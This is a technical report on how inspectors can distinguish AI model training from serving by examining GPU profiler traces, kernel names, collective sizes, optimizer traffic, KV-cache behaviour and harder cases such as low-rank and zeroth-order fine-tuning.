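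Attention's forward pass multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into probabilities *P*, and multiplies *P* by the values. The backward pass computes the gradients of all three inputs. *RATrain* (2026), which describes a training system for a supercomputer, lists the results as *dV*, *dP*, *dS*, *dQ* and *dK*, which are the gradients of the values, probabilities, scores, queries and keys. Four of these each need a matrix multiplication, compared with two in the forward pass, and many implementations add a fifth multiplication to recompute the scores. RATrain avoids the fifth by loading probabilities saved during the forward pass. Many implementations combine these steps in one or two kernels, so an inspector who can't see kernel names may have to rely on the inputs and outputs. Three outputs shaped like the queries, keys and values are a good sign of attention's backward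 pass.

The durations of attention kernels are less reliable. In the Llama trace, the backward operation took 1.6 times as long as the forward one. *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in language model training, found that attention's backward pass could get faster when the batch size doubled, despite doing more arithmetic. It also found that the multiplications in the feed-forward part of each layer (which contains Llama's 28,672-wide matrices) dominated both passes in most settings. These large multiplications are the best place to start looking for weight gradients.

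Another clue is that the backward pass goes through the layers from last to first, and through the steps within each layer in reverse. An inspector can see this reversal even if every layer has the same dimensions, because the narrowing matrix comes before the expanding ones. The backward pass also tends to launch more small kernels than the forward pass. *SLAI T-Rex* found that when PyTorch ran operations one by one, the backward versions of some simple calculations split into several small kernels.

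Two further clues depend on the hardware and software:

- **Extra transposes.** The forward pass reads matrices only along their rows, according to *Performance Considerations*, while the backward pass also reads them along their columns. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, can't do this efficiently in FP8, so the software has to make transposed copies. An FP8 job on Hopper that keeps transposing its activations is therefore more likely to be training. The clue disappears in 16-bit formats and on the newer Blackwell GPUs.
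- **Layout letters in kernel names.** NVIDIA uses codes such as "tnn" to record whether each matrix in a multiplication is transposed. The kernel in the forum question *What is this kernel 'nvjet_tst_112x64_64x9_1x2_h_bz_bias_TNN'?* ends in the same letters. The three multiplications of a linear layer transpose their inputs differently, so training should produce a wider mix of endings than serving. But a commenter in that discussion doubted that NVIDIA meant these names for public identification, and their format could change without notice.

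A site operator trying to hide training can rename kernels, but cannot compute ordinary gradients without doing extra arithmetic. Because that arithmetic also uses energy, Rahman and Tajdari treat this requirement as a physical constraint on both dishonest cloud customers and dishonest site operators.

### The gradient exchange depends on the weights, not the tokens

In PyTorch traces on NVIDIA GPUs, the kernels that combine gradients have names beginning with "nccl". PyTorch's examples are `NCCL_AllReduce` and `NCCL_ReduceScatter`. Serving can use collective operations too, so their sizes are more useful than their names for recognizing a training step.

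#### All-reduce

In the common ring method, *n* GPUs each cut their gradients into *n* pieces. In each of the first *n* − 1 rounds, every GPU passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values. Each GPU then holds the complete sum for one piece. Another *n* − 1 rounds pass these sums around until every GPU has all of them. Each GPU has sent 2(*n* − 1) pieces, each 1/*n* of the total, so the traffic per GPU is

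2(*n* − 1)/*n* × the size of the gradients.

*Profiling Distributed Training*, a chapter of an online book, uses the same formula to predict how long an all-reduce should take. A model with a billion parameters and 2-byte gradients has 2 GB of gradients. Each GPU sends 3.5 GB in a group of eight GPUs and 3.9 GB in a group of 64. The NCCL log lists the size of the data to be summed (2 GB, usually in several parts), so an inspector should compare the logged size with the number of weights and use the formula only for network traffic.

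In serving, an all-reduce usually adds up the intermediate results of a layer that is split across several GPUs. Its size grows and shrinks with the number of tokens in the batch, whereas a gradient all-reduce in training stays the same size whatever the batch. With 4,096 tokens, 8,192 features and 2-byte numbers, the serving all-reduce is 67 MB.

Training software usually starts exchanging the gradients of the last layers while the GPU is still computing those of the earlier layers, so the trace shows communication overlapping with the backward pass. An inspector who looks only for a separate block of communication after it would miss many training jobs.

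#### Reduce-scatter and all-gather

Large models often use sharded training, in which each GPU permanently stores only 1/*n* of the weights, gradients and optimizer data. For each layer, the typical sequence is:

1. An all-gather assembles the layer's full weights for the forward pass, and the GPU then discards the parts that belong to other GPUs.
2. A second all-gather assembles them again for the backward pass.
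3. A reduce-scatter adds up the gradients across the GPUs and leaves each GPU with the sum for its own share.

If the weights and gradients use the same number format, the traffic is 3(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the weights, which is 1.5 times the traffic of an all-reduce.

In the Llama trace, the sizes fit this sequence almost exactly. The dimensions of the multiplications and attention heads imply that each layer has about 856 million weights. At 4 bytes each, their gradients take up 3,264 MB (with 1 MB as 2<sup>20</sup> bytes). The trace lists 160 reduce-scatters of 3,264 MB, one for each layer in each of the two steps. It also lists 318 all-gathers, each with an input of 204 MB per GPU in a 2-byte format. Eight of these inputs make up one layer's weights, so the job appears to have used eight GPUs. Two all-gathers per layer per step would make 320. The software probably avoided the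 other two by keeping the last layer's weights in memory between the two passes.

An inspector can do the same calculation with any sharded training trace. The reduce-scatter is stronger evidence of training than the all-gather, because a server that splits its weights among GPUs might also use all-gathers to assemble them. Some servers use reduce-scatters for intermediate results, but the size of those reduce-scatters changes with the number of tokens.

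### The optimizer step moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic

Many jobs first clip the gradients, shrinking them all by the same factor if their overall size exceeds a limit. The software measures that size by squaring every gradient, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A trace that includes function names may contain `clip_grad_norm_`. Without names, the inspector can look for kernels that read data the size of all the gradients and output only a few numbers. In sharded training, each GPU measures only its own share of the gradients, so the GPUs then combine their results in a tiny collective, which often carries a single number.

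The optimizer step comes next. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight *w*, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η *m*/(√*v* + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages change, η is the size of the step and ε prevents division by zero. The formula leaves out a small correction that matters mainly at the start of training. In mixed precision, the model computes with 16-bit weights while the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy. The step then moves about 28 bytes per parameter:

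| Data | Bytes read | Bytes written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 0 |
| Master weight, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Average gradient *m*, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Average squared gradient *v*, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Weight for the next forward pass, 16-bit | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

For a billion parameters on one GPU, that is 28 GB. An H200 can move 4.8 TB per second, so the step takes at least 5.8 milliseconds. The GPU does only about a dozen simple calculations per parameter in this step, or less than one for every two bytes moved, compared with more than 5,000 per byte in the large matrix multiplications in the Llama trace. The matrix units, which do nearly all the arithmetic in the other phases, are almost idle during this step.

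The exact number of bytes depends on the job, rising to 30 with 32-bit gradients and falling with compressed averages. A different optimizer can also change which operations appear. Muon, which some developers use for large models, performs matrix multiplications, but on matrices shaped like the weights, with no token dimension. There is no obvious reason to run these repeatedly during serving.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer step was the most recognizable part of training in a GPU's electric current. They expected memory bandwidth to limit it, as in the calculation above, and it appeared as a short, deep dip. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete optimizer step. An inspector with a trace depends less on seeing the optimizer step, since a few weight gradients already show that the job is computing updates for its weights.

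#### Misleading optimizer names

PyTorch often processes many weight matrices with one operation. An example in PyTorch's documentation builds the Adam update from operations whose names begin with `_foreach`, and these typically launch kernels with `multi_tensor_apply` in their names. Such a kernel may therefore suggest an optimizer.

Searching a trace for `multi_tensor_apply` can mislead. The Llama trace contains 644 kernels in that category, but 640 of them come from `aten::_foreach_copy_`, which only copies data. The other four took 74 milliseconds in total and may be the optimizer. If they are, the optimizer used about 0.1% of the GPU's time, and a one-second capture at a random moment would usually miss it. The PyTorch operation `_fused_adam_` is a much better name to search for because it describes the calculation itself.

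### Why the cycle is not always forward, backward, update

The simplest training job repeats its phases in a fixed order. Large jobs often deviate from this pattern, so an inspector who expects a regular cycle could mistake them for something other than training.

#### Gradient accumulation

According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a guide to the computation and communication behind language models, training typically uses between one and ten million tokens for each update. That is usually too many to process at once. Suppose an update needs about four million tokens, and 64 GPUs each have room for 8,192. One pass covers about half a million tokens, so each GPU runs eight smaller batches, called micro-batches, and adds up their gradients before the optimizer changes the weights.

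When a job accumulates gradients over eight micro-batches, the trace shows eight forward and backward passes followed by one optimizer step. With ordinary all-reduce, the GPUs usually exchange gradients only during the last micro-batch, but sharded jobs may exchange them during every micro-batch to save memory. Every backward pass computes weight gradients, so they can appear even in a capture too short to include the optimizer step. The trace may also show additions of weight-sized data as the GPU adds each new gradient to the running total, although many jobs do this inside the matrix multiplication.

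The same problem affects measurements of electric current. Gargiulo and Kulp used only two to four micro-batches in their gradient accumulation recordings so that a complete cycle would fit in five seconds. Real jobs can take far longer per update, even without accumulation, as in the Llama trace.

#### Pipeline schedules

In pipeline training, each GPU holds a different group of layers and passes its results to the next. To keep all the GPUs busy, the job sends several micro-batches through one after another. The first GPU may run several forward passes before the first gradients come back, so a short capture from the beginning of the step could look like prefill. The GPU then alternates between forward and backward passes and finishes with the remaining backward passes. A GPU in the middle of the pipeline has no vocabulary layer or loss, so the inspector cannot use those as signs of training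 there.

Some schedules remove the boundary between the forward and backward passes. *DualPipe*, from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, runs both at the same time so that one can compute while the other communicates. DeepSeek has published a training trace that shows one forward and one backward chunk, each with four layers, overlapping in this way. The trace is genuine, but DeepSeek left out the communication between pipeline stages for simplicity, so an inspector would not find those sends and receives between GPUs in it.

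A schedule can also postpone the weight gradients. The previous GPU in the pipeline needs only the input gradient, so the software can compute the weight gradients later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The three multiplications may therefore be far apart in the trace, so the inspector should count them over a whole cycle.

#### Optimizers folded into the backward pass

Some jobs update each weight matrix as soon as its gradient is ready and then delete the gradient to save memory. In the trace, the inspector sees a small update after each weight gradient instead of a separate optimizer step.

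The amount of data stays the same. For the 8,192 by 28,672 matrix in the earlier example, an Adam update moves 6.6 GB, which takes about 1.4 milliseconds on an H200. Computing the weight gradient takes about 3.2 milliseconds at NVIDIA's measured speed. The trace therefore shows heavy matrix arithmetic repeatedly paired with heavy memory traffic, which is arguably easier to recognize than one update at the end. But this method doesn't combine easily with gradient accumulation or clipping, because both normally require keeping the gradients until all of them are ready.

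### Which signs to trust

The table ranks the signs for ordinary training, in which every weight can change. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence, because low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices, lacks the large weight gradients, and forward-only training has no backward pass. The rankings assume that the trace is accurate, except that names rank below dimensions and sizes because they are the easiest part for a site operator to change.

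| Rank | Sign | Strength | Other possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weight gradients for most large matrices, followed by an update that reads and rewrites all those weights | Nearly conclusive | None in normal serving |
| 2 | Weight gradients for most large matrices, one for each input gradient and for every one or two forward multiplications | Nearly conclusive that the job computes gradients for its weights | Research that studies a model's gradients without changing it |
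| 3 | All-reduces or reduce-scatters that together match the size of all the gradients and do not change with the number of tokens | Strong | Averaging the weights of several models |
| 4 | Attention's backward pass, or layers running in reverse order | Strong | Research that needs only the gradients of the inputs |
| 5 | Names such as `AddmmBackward0` and `_fused_adam_` | Strong if the names are honest | Changed or invented names |
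| 6 | Memory traffic of about 28 bytes per parameter with little matrix arithmetic, once per cycle | Suggestive | Copying or converting weights |
| 7 | A measurement of all the gradients that produces one number, then a tiny collective | Suggestive | Checks on other large data |
| 8 | Vocabulary scores and a loss for every token | Suggestive | Grading existing text |
| 9 | Repeated transposes of activations in FP8 on Hopper GPUs | Suggestive | Other changes of data layout |
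| 10 | All-gathers of weights, `multi_tensor_apply` kernels, or a long regular cycle | Weak | Sharded serving, data copies, or serving with steady demand |

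## How to recognize prefill and decode serving in a trace

A trace with no weight gradients may come from a serving job, or it may have ended before a training job's backward pass began. An inspector therefore needs positive signs of serving too. The best one is a run of decode steps, which ordinary training doesn't need. In each step, the GPU passes a few dozen tokens through the whole model, reads the key-value cache in every layer and picks the next tokens, then starts again a few milliseconds later.

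### One request, from prompt to answer

Most large services use a serving engine, software that groups users' requests into batches and manages the GPU's memory. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. A request goes through roughly the same stages in each:

1. The engine reserves memory for the request's keys and values. It hands out this memory in small blocks, or pages, so engineers call the result a paged cache.
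2. Prefill runs the whole prompt through the layers. In each layer the GPU multiplies by the large weight matrices, writes the keys and values of every prompt token to the cache, and computes attention. At the end, a sampling kernel picks the first token of the answer.
3. Each decode step uses the same weight matrices, but the inputs have only one row per request. Attention reads the cache, and sampling picks the next token.
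4. When the answer is complete, the engine gives the memory to another request.

The documentation for vLLM includes a kernel summary from a Hopper GPU. Its largest entries are:

| Kernel name contains | What the kernel does | Launches | Share of GPU time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `sm90_xmma_gemm_bf16` (four variants) | Multiplies by weight matrices | 70,857 | 82.7% |
| `act_and_mul_kernel` | Applies the activation function in the feed-forward part | 18,912 | 5.0% |
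| `FlashAttnFwdSm90` | Computes attention | 21,312 | 4.1% |
| `fused_add_rms_norm` | Rescales values between steps | 37,824 | 2.6% |
| `rotary_embedding_kernel` | Encodes each token's position | 18,912 | 1.9% |
| `reshape_and_cache_flash_kernel` | Writes keys and values to the cache | 18,880 | 0.7% |

The counts fit a 32-layer model that ran 591 times and wrote to the cache in 590 of those passes. vLLM's example commands use Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

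The name of the cache-write kernel is the most useful one to search for, because ordinary training keeps no KV cache. The inspector should search for `reshape_and_cache` rather than the full name, so that the search also finds vLLM's `reshape_and_cache_kernel_flash`. The attention kernel's name is less informative, because FlashAttention's forward kernels also appear in training.

Some engines use different attention kernels for prefill and decode. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Head, Multi-Query, and Group-Query Attention*, TensorRT-LLM's prefill uses one main attention kernel plus extra kernels that prepare the inputs and fill the cache. Its decode uses either the masked multi-head attention kernel or a faster kernel, XQA. The masked kernel encodes positions and converts number formats itself, so a decode step may have no separate kernels for those tasks.

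In vLLM's Triton attention code, decode may launch two attention kernels per layer. One new token per request is too little work to fill the GPU, so the first kernel splits the cache into pieces and processes them in parallel, and the second combines the results.

All these names can change. AMD's *The Trace2Tree data model* (2026) describes a matrix multiplication that appears as `nvjet_*` or `cutlass_*` on an H100 and as `Cijk_Ailk_Bljk_*` on AMD's MI300. Documentation also goes out of date. For example, vLLM's *Paged Attention* carries a warning that it no longer describes the current code. The inspector should check names against the source code of the version the site operator runs, and ask for input shapes, which vLLM's profiler leaves out by default.

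SGLang can label each step in the trace. The examples in SGLang's *Benchmark and Profiling* include `EXTEND` for a prefill step with 1,025 tokens and `DECODE` for a step with 64 requests and 100,032 cached tokens. The site operator's software writes these labels, so the inspector should check them against the kernels.

### Decode reads every weight to process a few tokens

Suppose an engine serves the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 16-bit weights and splits each weight matrix across eight H200s. The weights take 140 GB, or 17.5 GB per GPU. That is far too much to keep in on-chip memory between steps, so each GPU has to read all 17.5 GB again at every decode step. At 4.8 TB per second, this takes about 3.6 milliseconds.

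Each weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so a batch of *B* requests requires *B* calculations per byte of weights. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, which is about 206 for every byte it can read. A batch of 64 needs only 64 per byte, less than a third of that. The arithmetic alone would take 1.1 milliseconds, so the matrix units spend most of the step waiting for data.

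The table gives the shortest possible time for each multiplication in one layer. That time depends on the arithmetic in prefill and on reading the weights in decode.

| Linear layer | Weights on each GPU | Prefill, 4,096 tokens | Decode, 64 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries, keys and values | 8,192 × 1,280 | 87 µs | 4.4 µs |
| Attention output | 1,024 × 8,192 | 69 µs | 3.5 µs |
| Two expanding matrices, combined | 8,192 × 7,168 | 486 µs | 24.5 µs |
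| Narrowing matrix | 3,584 × 8,192 | 243 µs | 12.2 µs |

The decode batch has 1/64 as many tokens as the prefill, but its multiplications take about 1/20 as long. If the decode batch grows from 32 requests to 64, its multiplication times should barely change, whereas doubling the tokens in a large prefill should roughly double the prefill's times. An inspector can use this difference to recognize decode even if kernel names and labels are missing, as long as the trace covers batches of different sizes.

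The same calculation can expose a false declaration. If a trace shows complete decode steps of two milliseconds, the trace can't come from this model in this format on eight H200s. A smaller model or 4-bit weights could explain the short steps.

Some tools do this arithmetic automatically. AMD's *Profiling options in Magpie's benchmark mode* (2026) describes separate reports for prefill, decode and mixed steps. Each report lists the calculations per byte for each operation and whether arithmetic or memory limits its speed.

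#### The key-value cache

Attention works in parallel parts called heads. The attention inputs in Jassani and colleagues' Llama trace have 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, each of size 128. For each token, the cache stores a key and a value for each of the 8 heads in each of the 80 layers, at two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB.

SGLang's example batch of 64 requests and 100,032 cached tokens would therefore need 32.8 GB of cache for this model, or 4.1 GB on each of the eight GPUs. Reading the cache adds at least 0.85 milliseconds, which brings the whole step to about 4.5 milliseconds. If the attention kernels' combined time in such a step were under 0.85 milliseconds, either the label would be wrong or the cache would be in a smaller format.

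A larger batch allows more calculations per byte of weights read but not per byte of cache, because each request normally has its own cache. AMD's *Inference performance analysis in TraceLens* (2026) gives formulas for attention's calculations and data. With one new token, *N* cached tokens, *H*<sub>Q</sub> query heads, *H*<sub>KV</sub> key-value heads and head size *d*, attention in one layer takes 4*NH*<sub>Q</sub>*d* calculations. In 16-bit numbers, the keys and values take up 4*NH*<sub>KV</sub>*d* bytes. The ratio is *H*<sub>Q</sub>/*H*<sub>KV</sub>, or 8 calculations per byte for this Llama, whatever the batch size. The same formulas give about 1,800 calculations per byte for the prefill of a 4,096-token prompt.

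Decode attention also gets slower as the answers get longer. In this example, each step adds 64 tokens to the cache, so after a thousand steps the cache would be 64% larger if no request had finished. The weight multiplications would still take the same time. An inspector who plots both times over many steps should see attention time rise gradually and drop when a long request ends. Training on fixed-length sequences doesn't produce this pattern.

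### Serving sends many small messages

When an engine splits each weight matrix across several GPUs, the GPUs usually need two all-reduces per layer to add up their partial results, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 all-reduces per decode step. With 64 tokens, 8,192 features per token and two bytes per number, each all-reduce handles about 1 MB.

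Suppose many copies of the same model train together, each split across eight GPUs in the same way. Each GPU holds 17.5 GB of 16-bit gradients and has to sum them with the gradients on the GPUs that hold the same part of the other copies. By the ring formula, it sends nearly 35 GB per training step to do this. Training also needs the all-reduces within each copy.

By the same formula, a decode step sends only about 0.3 GB per GPU, but a step may take just five milliseconds, so each GPU could send almost 600 GB in ten seconds. A high total is not a sign of training, so the inspector should look at the size of each message and which GPUs exchange it.

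Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training. Groups of perhaps 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside, which could carry tokens but not gradients. The new tokens from a batch of 64 take up a few hundred bytes, so the limit would hardly affect a server that fits inside one group.

Searching kernel names for "nccl" can miss much of the communication in a serving trace. Chen, Wang and Fang (2026), in *When a Faster Kernel Doesn't Speed Up Serving*, profiled SGLang on eight AMD GPUs and found that communication took 12% of GPU time. One of the communication kernels was `cross_device_reduce_2stage`. AMD's *Performance report column reference* describes a rule that counts a kernel as communication only if its name contains "nccl", so the rule would count this kernel as computation.

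A kernel name that contains "nccl" may not show which collective operation ran. In the forum thread *Why the nccl communication type is miss in Pytorch profiler*, a user who profiled Llama 3 decoding on AMD GPUs found records named only `ncclDevKernel_Generic`. Another record in the same trace showed a broadcast of 4,001 integers among eight GPUs.

### Why real serving traces look less tidy

#### Mixed batches

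Requests arrive at different times, so engines often add a new prompt to a batch that is already decoding. In an SGLang example, a `MIXED` step has 2,048 prompt tokens and 64 decode tokens. The linear layers process all 2,112 together, so their multiplications look like those in prefill. The inspector can still find the decode requests in attention, where each has one query and many cached keys. In such a step, each all-reduce in the Llama example would grow from 1 MB to 35 MB.

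AMD estimates how often mixed steps should occur on a busy server. In one example, 32 requests run at once and each answer has between 819 and 1,024 tokens. Each request needs one prefill and about 922 steps. Because 32 requests share the steps, about one step in 29 includes a prefill, assuming the engine processes each prompt in a single step. AMD's *Generate a PyTorch inference performance report* (2026) describes a tool that uses labels the engine adds to the trace to separate mixed steps from decode-only ones. It also warns that replaying CUDA graphs, which many engines do for decode, removes input shapes from the trace.

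#### Chunked prefill

A long prompt can hold up everyone else's decode steps, so engines often split it into chunks. Each chunk computes attention over itself and everything before it. If *N*<sub>Q</sub> is the number of tokens in the chunk and *N*<sub>KV</sub> the number up to its end, AMD's formula makes the work proportional to

*N*<sub>Q</sub>*N*<sub>KV</sub> − *N*<sub>Q</sub>²/2.

When a prompt is split into four equal chunks, the attention work is in the ratio 1:3:5:7, while the linear layers do the same amount of work for each chunk. A training job that processes whole sequences has as many queries as keys, so a trace with 2,048 queries and 8,192 keys suggests chunked prefill, but doesn't prove it, because some training jobs also split long sequences.

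Prefill chunks can still slow down decode requests in the same batch. *Nexus* (2025) avoids this by splitting one GPU's resources between prefill and decode so that they run side by side, and it reaches up to 2.2 times the throughput of vLLM. In a trace of such a system, the large multiplications from prefill overlap with the thin ones from decode, and an inspector should separate them before looking for a cycle.

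#### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. This pass typically has about three query tokens per request, according to PyTorch. The trace alternates between two sets of weight matrices, one much smaller than the other. SGLang labels the main model's steps `TARGET_VERIFY`.

With three tokens for each of 64 requests, the matrix multiplications have 192 rows, just below the point where arithmetic starts to limit an H200. With eight tokens per request, they have 512 rows, and memory no longer limits the step as it usually does in decode, though the long cache reads remain.

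#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, called experts. If the experts are on different GPUs, the job delivers the tokens and returns the results using all-to-all collectives, in which every GPU sends different data to each of the others.

All-to-alls occur in both training and serving. DeepSeek has published traces of its mixture-of-experts models with the experts spread over 64 GPUs for training, 32 for prefill and 128 for decode. The batch sizes differ more clearly, with 16,000 tokens per GPU in prefill but only 128 requests per GPU in decode. During decode, the GPU's processors start the transfer and then go back to computing while the network hardware moves the data, so the length of a communication kernel may be a poor measure of how long the transfer took. DeepSeek simulated perfectly even use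 of the experts for these traces, so real traces should be more irregular.

Chen and colleagues' trace comes from another mixture-of-experts model, Kimi K2.5. Multiplications by expert weights took 35% of GPU time. The trace also has a category called "TopK", which an inspector could mistake for token sampling. In the run with a 16-bit cache, the "TopK" kernels ran 51,360 times, exactly half as often as the expert multiplications. There are two kinds of expert multiplication, so the "TopK" kernels almost certainly run once per layer to choose experts.

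#### Separate prefill and decode machines

Some services run prefill and decode on different machines because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth. The prefill machine computes the cache for a prompt and sends it to a decode machine, which produces the answer. SGLang and NVIDIA's serving framework Dynamo support this arrangement.

SGLang requires users to profile prefill and decode machines separately, so the inspector will have one trace with almost no decode and another with almost no prefill. The inspector can use the size of the cache to check whether the two are connected. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a 4,096-token prompt produces 1.34 GB of cache, or 168 MB from each of eight GPUs. If a supposed prefill machine processes millions of tokens and sends no caches, the site operator has to explain what the results are for. The transfers may not appear as kernels,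 so the inspector may need network records to find them.

Request logs could also help. llm-d, an open-source system for running vLLM on many machines, can keep one identifier on a request from the gateway through prefill to decode. The operator controls these logs too, but they make it easier to choose a request and ask for the matching parts of the prefill and decode traces.

Running prefill and decode on separate machines also complicates Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limit. A link fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients would also be too slow to send KV caches, so the prefill and decode machines would have to be in the same group of chips.

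### When the trace shows only prefill

Prefill runs the same multiplications as the forward pass of training, and attention in both normally lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. The differences are mostly in what the job keeps and what it does next:

| | Prefill | Training forward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keys and values | Go into a cache for later decode steps | Stay in memory until the backward pass |
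| Vocabulary scores | Usually only for the last token of each prompt | For every token, followed by a loss |
| Batch size | Changes with users' prompts | Usually fixed |
| Next heavy work | Decode, or another prefill | A backward pass, or the forward pass of another micro-batch |

Cache writes and varying prompt lengths suggest prefill, but the absence of weight gradients, collectives that match the size of the gradients, and optimizer updates is stronger evidence. That absence means little unless the trace covers a period when training would have produced them. Prefilling a 4,096-token prompt takes at least 72 milliseconds in the eight-GPU example, so a one-second trace could contain a dozen complete passes. However, a one-second extract from the Llama training trace could fall entirely within a single seven-second forward pass and show none of these signs of training.

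If a trace shows several complete forward passes, each running from the first layer to the vocabulary scores, with no backward pass in between, it rules out the simplest kind of training but not forward-only training. On a GPU that holds only some of the layers, several forward passes in a row may be the start of a pipeline training schedule, so the inspector should ask for a longer trace and for traces from the other GPUs in the job.

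A job with few decode steps may still be serving. In Chen and colleagues' run with a 16-bit cache, the main decode attention kernel ran 1,464 times, while the kernels that choose experts ran 51,360 times. This suggests that only about 3% of the passes were pure decode steps. Decode attention took 0.02% of GPU time, less than any other category in the trace, so an inspector who looked only at the most time-consuming kernels would have missed the clearest sign of serving.

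## Workloads that look like both training and serving, or like neither

Even a genuine trace that is long enough and correctly read may not show whether a site operator has kept to an agreement. Some kinds of training lack the usual signs of training, and some permitted research has them. Much of the serving at AI companies is done only to produce data for a training run.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

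Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices, called an adapter, beside each one. For a frozen *m* × *n* matrix *W*, the layer computes

*Y* = *XW* + *XAB*

where *A* is *m* × *r*, *B* is *r* × *n*, and the rank *r* is small. The job trains *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers instead of *mn*, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. With a rank of 16, the 8,192 by 28,672 matrix from the earlier example has 589,824 trainable numbers instead of 235 million, or 0.25%. Adapters on all seven matrices in each of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 80 layers have about 207 million, or 0.3% of the model's weights.

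The table shows what happens to the multiplications for that matrix and a batch of 4,096 tokens.

| Multiplication | Output | Operations (billions) | Ordinary training | Low-rank fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, *XW* | 4,096 × 28,672 | 1,924 | Yes | Yes |
| Input gradient, *dY* *W*ᵀ | 4,096 × 8,192 | 1,924 | Yes | Yes |
| Weight gradient, *X*ᵀ*dY* | 8,192 × 28,672 | 1,924 | Yes | No |
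| Gradient of *A* | 8,192 × 16 | 1.1 | No | Yes |
| Gradient of *B* | 16 × 28,672 | 3.8 | No | Yes |
| Other adapter multiplications | Various | 9.7 | No | Yes |

The large weight gradient disappears because *W* doesn't change. The input gradient stays because the adapters in earlier layers need it. An inspector who searches only for large weight gradients will find none, and the two large multiplications that remain could both be mistaken for forward multiplications in prefill, so the inspector is likely to conclude wrongly that the GPUs are serving.

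The other signs shrink too. In 16-bit numbers, the gradients take up 0.4 GB instead of 141 GB, and an Adam update moves about 6 GB instead of nearly 2 TB. Attention's backward pass and the reversed order of the layers still appear, and an inspector who sees them should look for the small gradients of *A* and *B*. Thin multiplications alone don't prove training, because serving engines apply finished adapters in the same way. Coarser evidence is also less reliable here. Low-rank fine-tuning was the only disguised workload that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught less than half the time.

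Low-rank fine-tuning saves a lot of memory but only about a third of the arithmetic. Fine-tuning the Llama this way would reach 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold in the draft treaty, after about 35 billion tokens. So once the inspector has found the adapter gradients, they still need to know how many tokens the job has processed and how the agreement counts fine-tuning.

### Training without a backward pass

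Zeroth-order methods estimate by trial and error how each weight should change, instead of computing gradients. They choose a random direction *d* for all the weights, run the model with its weights moved slightly along *d* and then slightly the other way, and compare the losses:

*c* = [*L*(*w* + ε*d*) − *L*(*w* − ε*d*)] / 2ε

*w* ← *w* − η*cd*

If moving along *d* made the loss worse, *c* is positive and the update moves the weights in the opposite direction. Evolution strategies extend this idea by making many random changes to the model, scoring each variant, and adding the changes together, counting those that scored well more heavily.

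Until recently, few people expected this to work on models with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 variants per update. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 31.2% to 66.8%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 55.1% and 54.2%. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, their model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. These methods can also need little GPU memory. *DistZO2* (2025) describes zeroth-order methods that fine-tune models of up to 175 billion parameters with 18 GB of it, by keeping weights on the host.

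#### What the trace shows

A simple implementation of zeroth-order optimization is easy to notice. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Li and Ding, 2026) reports that a typical step writes all the model's weights four times: to move them one way, move them the other way, restore them and apply the update. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one such implementation moved 1,093 GB of weight data per step. There is no reason to keep rewriting weights when serving a model, so an inspector who saw this traffic between forward passes would have good grounds to suspect training.

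Li and Ding also show how to avoid nearly all of this weight traffic by storing the changes as low-rank adapters and sending each trial to vLLM as an ordinary request. Weight traffic falls to 1.35 GB per step, and a complete training step takes 93.0 milliseconds, compared with 91.9 for the same forward passes without any training. vLLM can put training requests and users' requests in the same GPU batch. Li and Ding measured speed on 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but most of their tests of learning used much smaller models.

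The trace of such a job looks like that of a server with adapters, so the likely mistake is to classify it as serving. When the job learns from existing text, its requests return a loss, whereas users' requests write to the cache and sample a token. The job also runs each text twice, so the lengths of its requests should come in matching pairs. But when the job scores answers that the model writes, as in Countdown, its requests decode and sample just as users' requests do.

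Scher and Thiergart's proposed bandwidth limit doesn't help much either. GPUs running an evolution strategy can rebuild each other's random changes from shared seeds, so they need to exchange only one score per variant instead of gradients.

#### What would settle it

The trace doesn't show whether the model has changed. To find out, the inspector could ask for a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in GPU memory at the start and end of a period, computed by software that the inspector trusts. The fingerprint must also cover the adapters, because Li and Ding's method can leave the original weights frozen for an entire run. Services also load new adapters for legitimate reasons, so if the fingerprint changes, the inspector would need to ask where the new weights came from.

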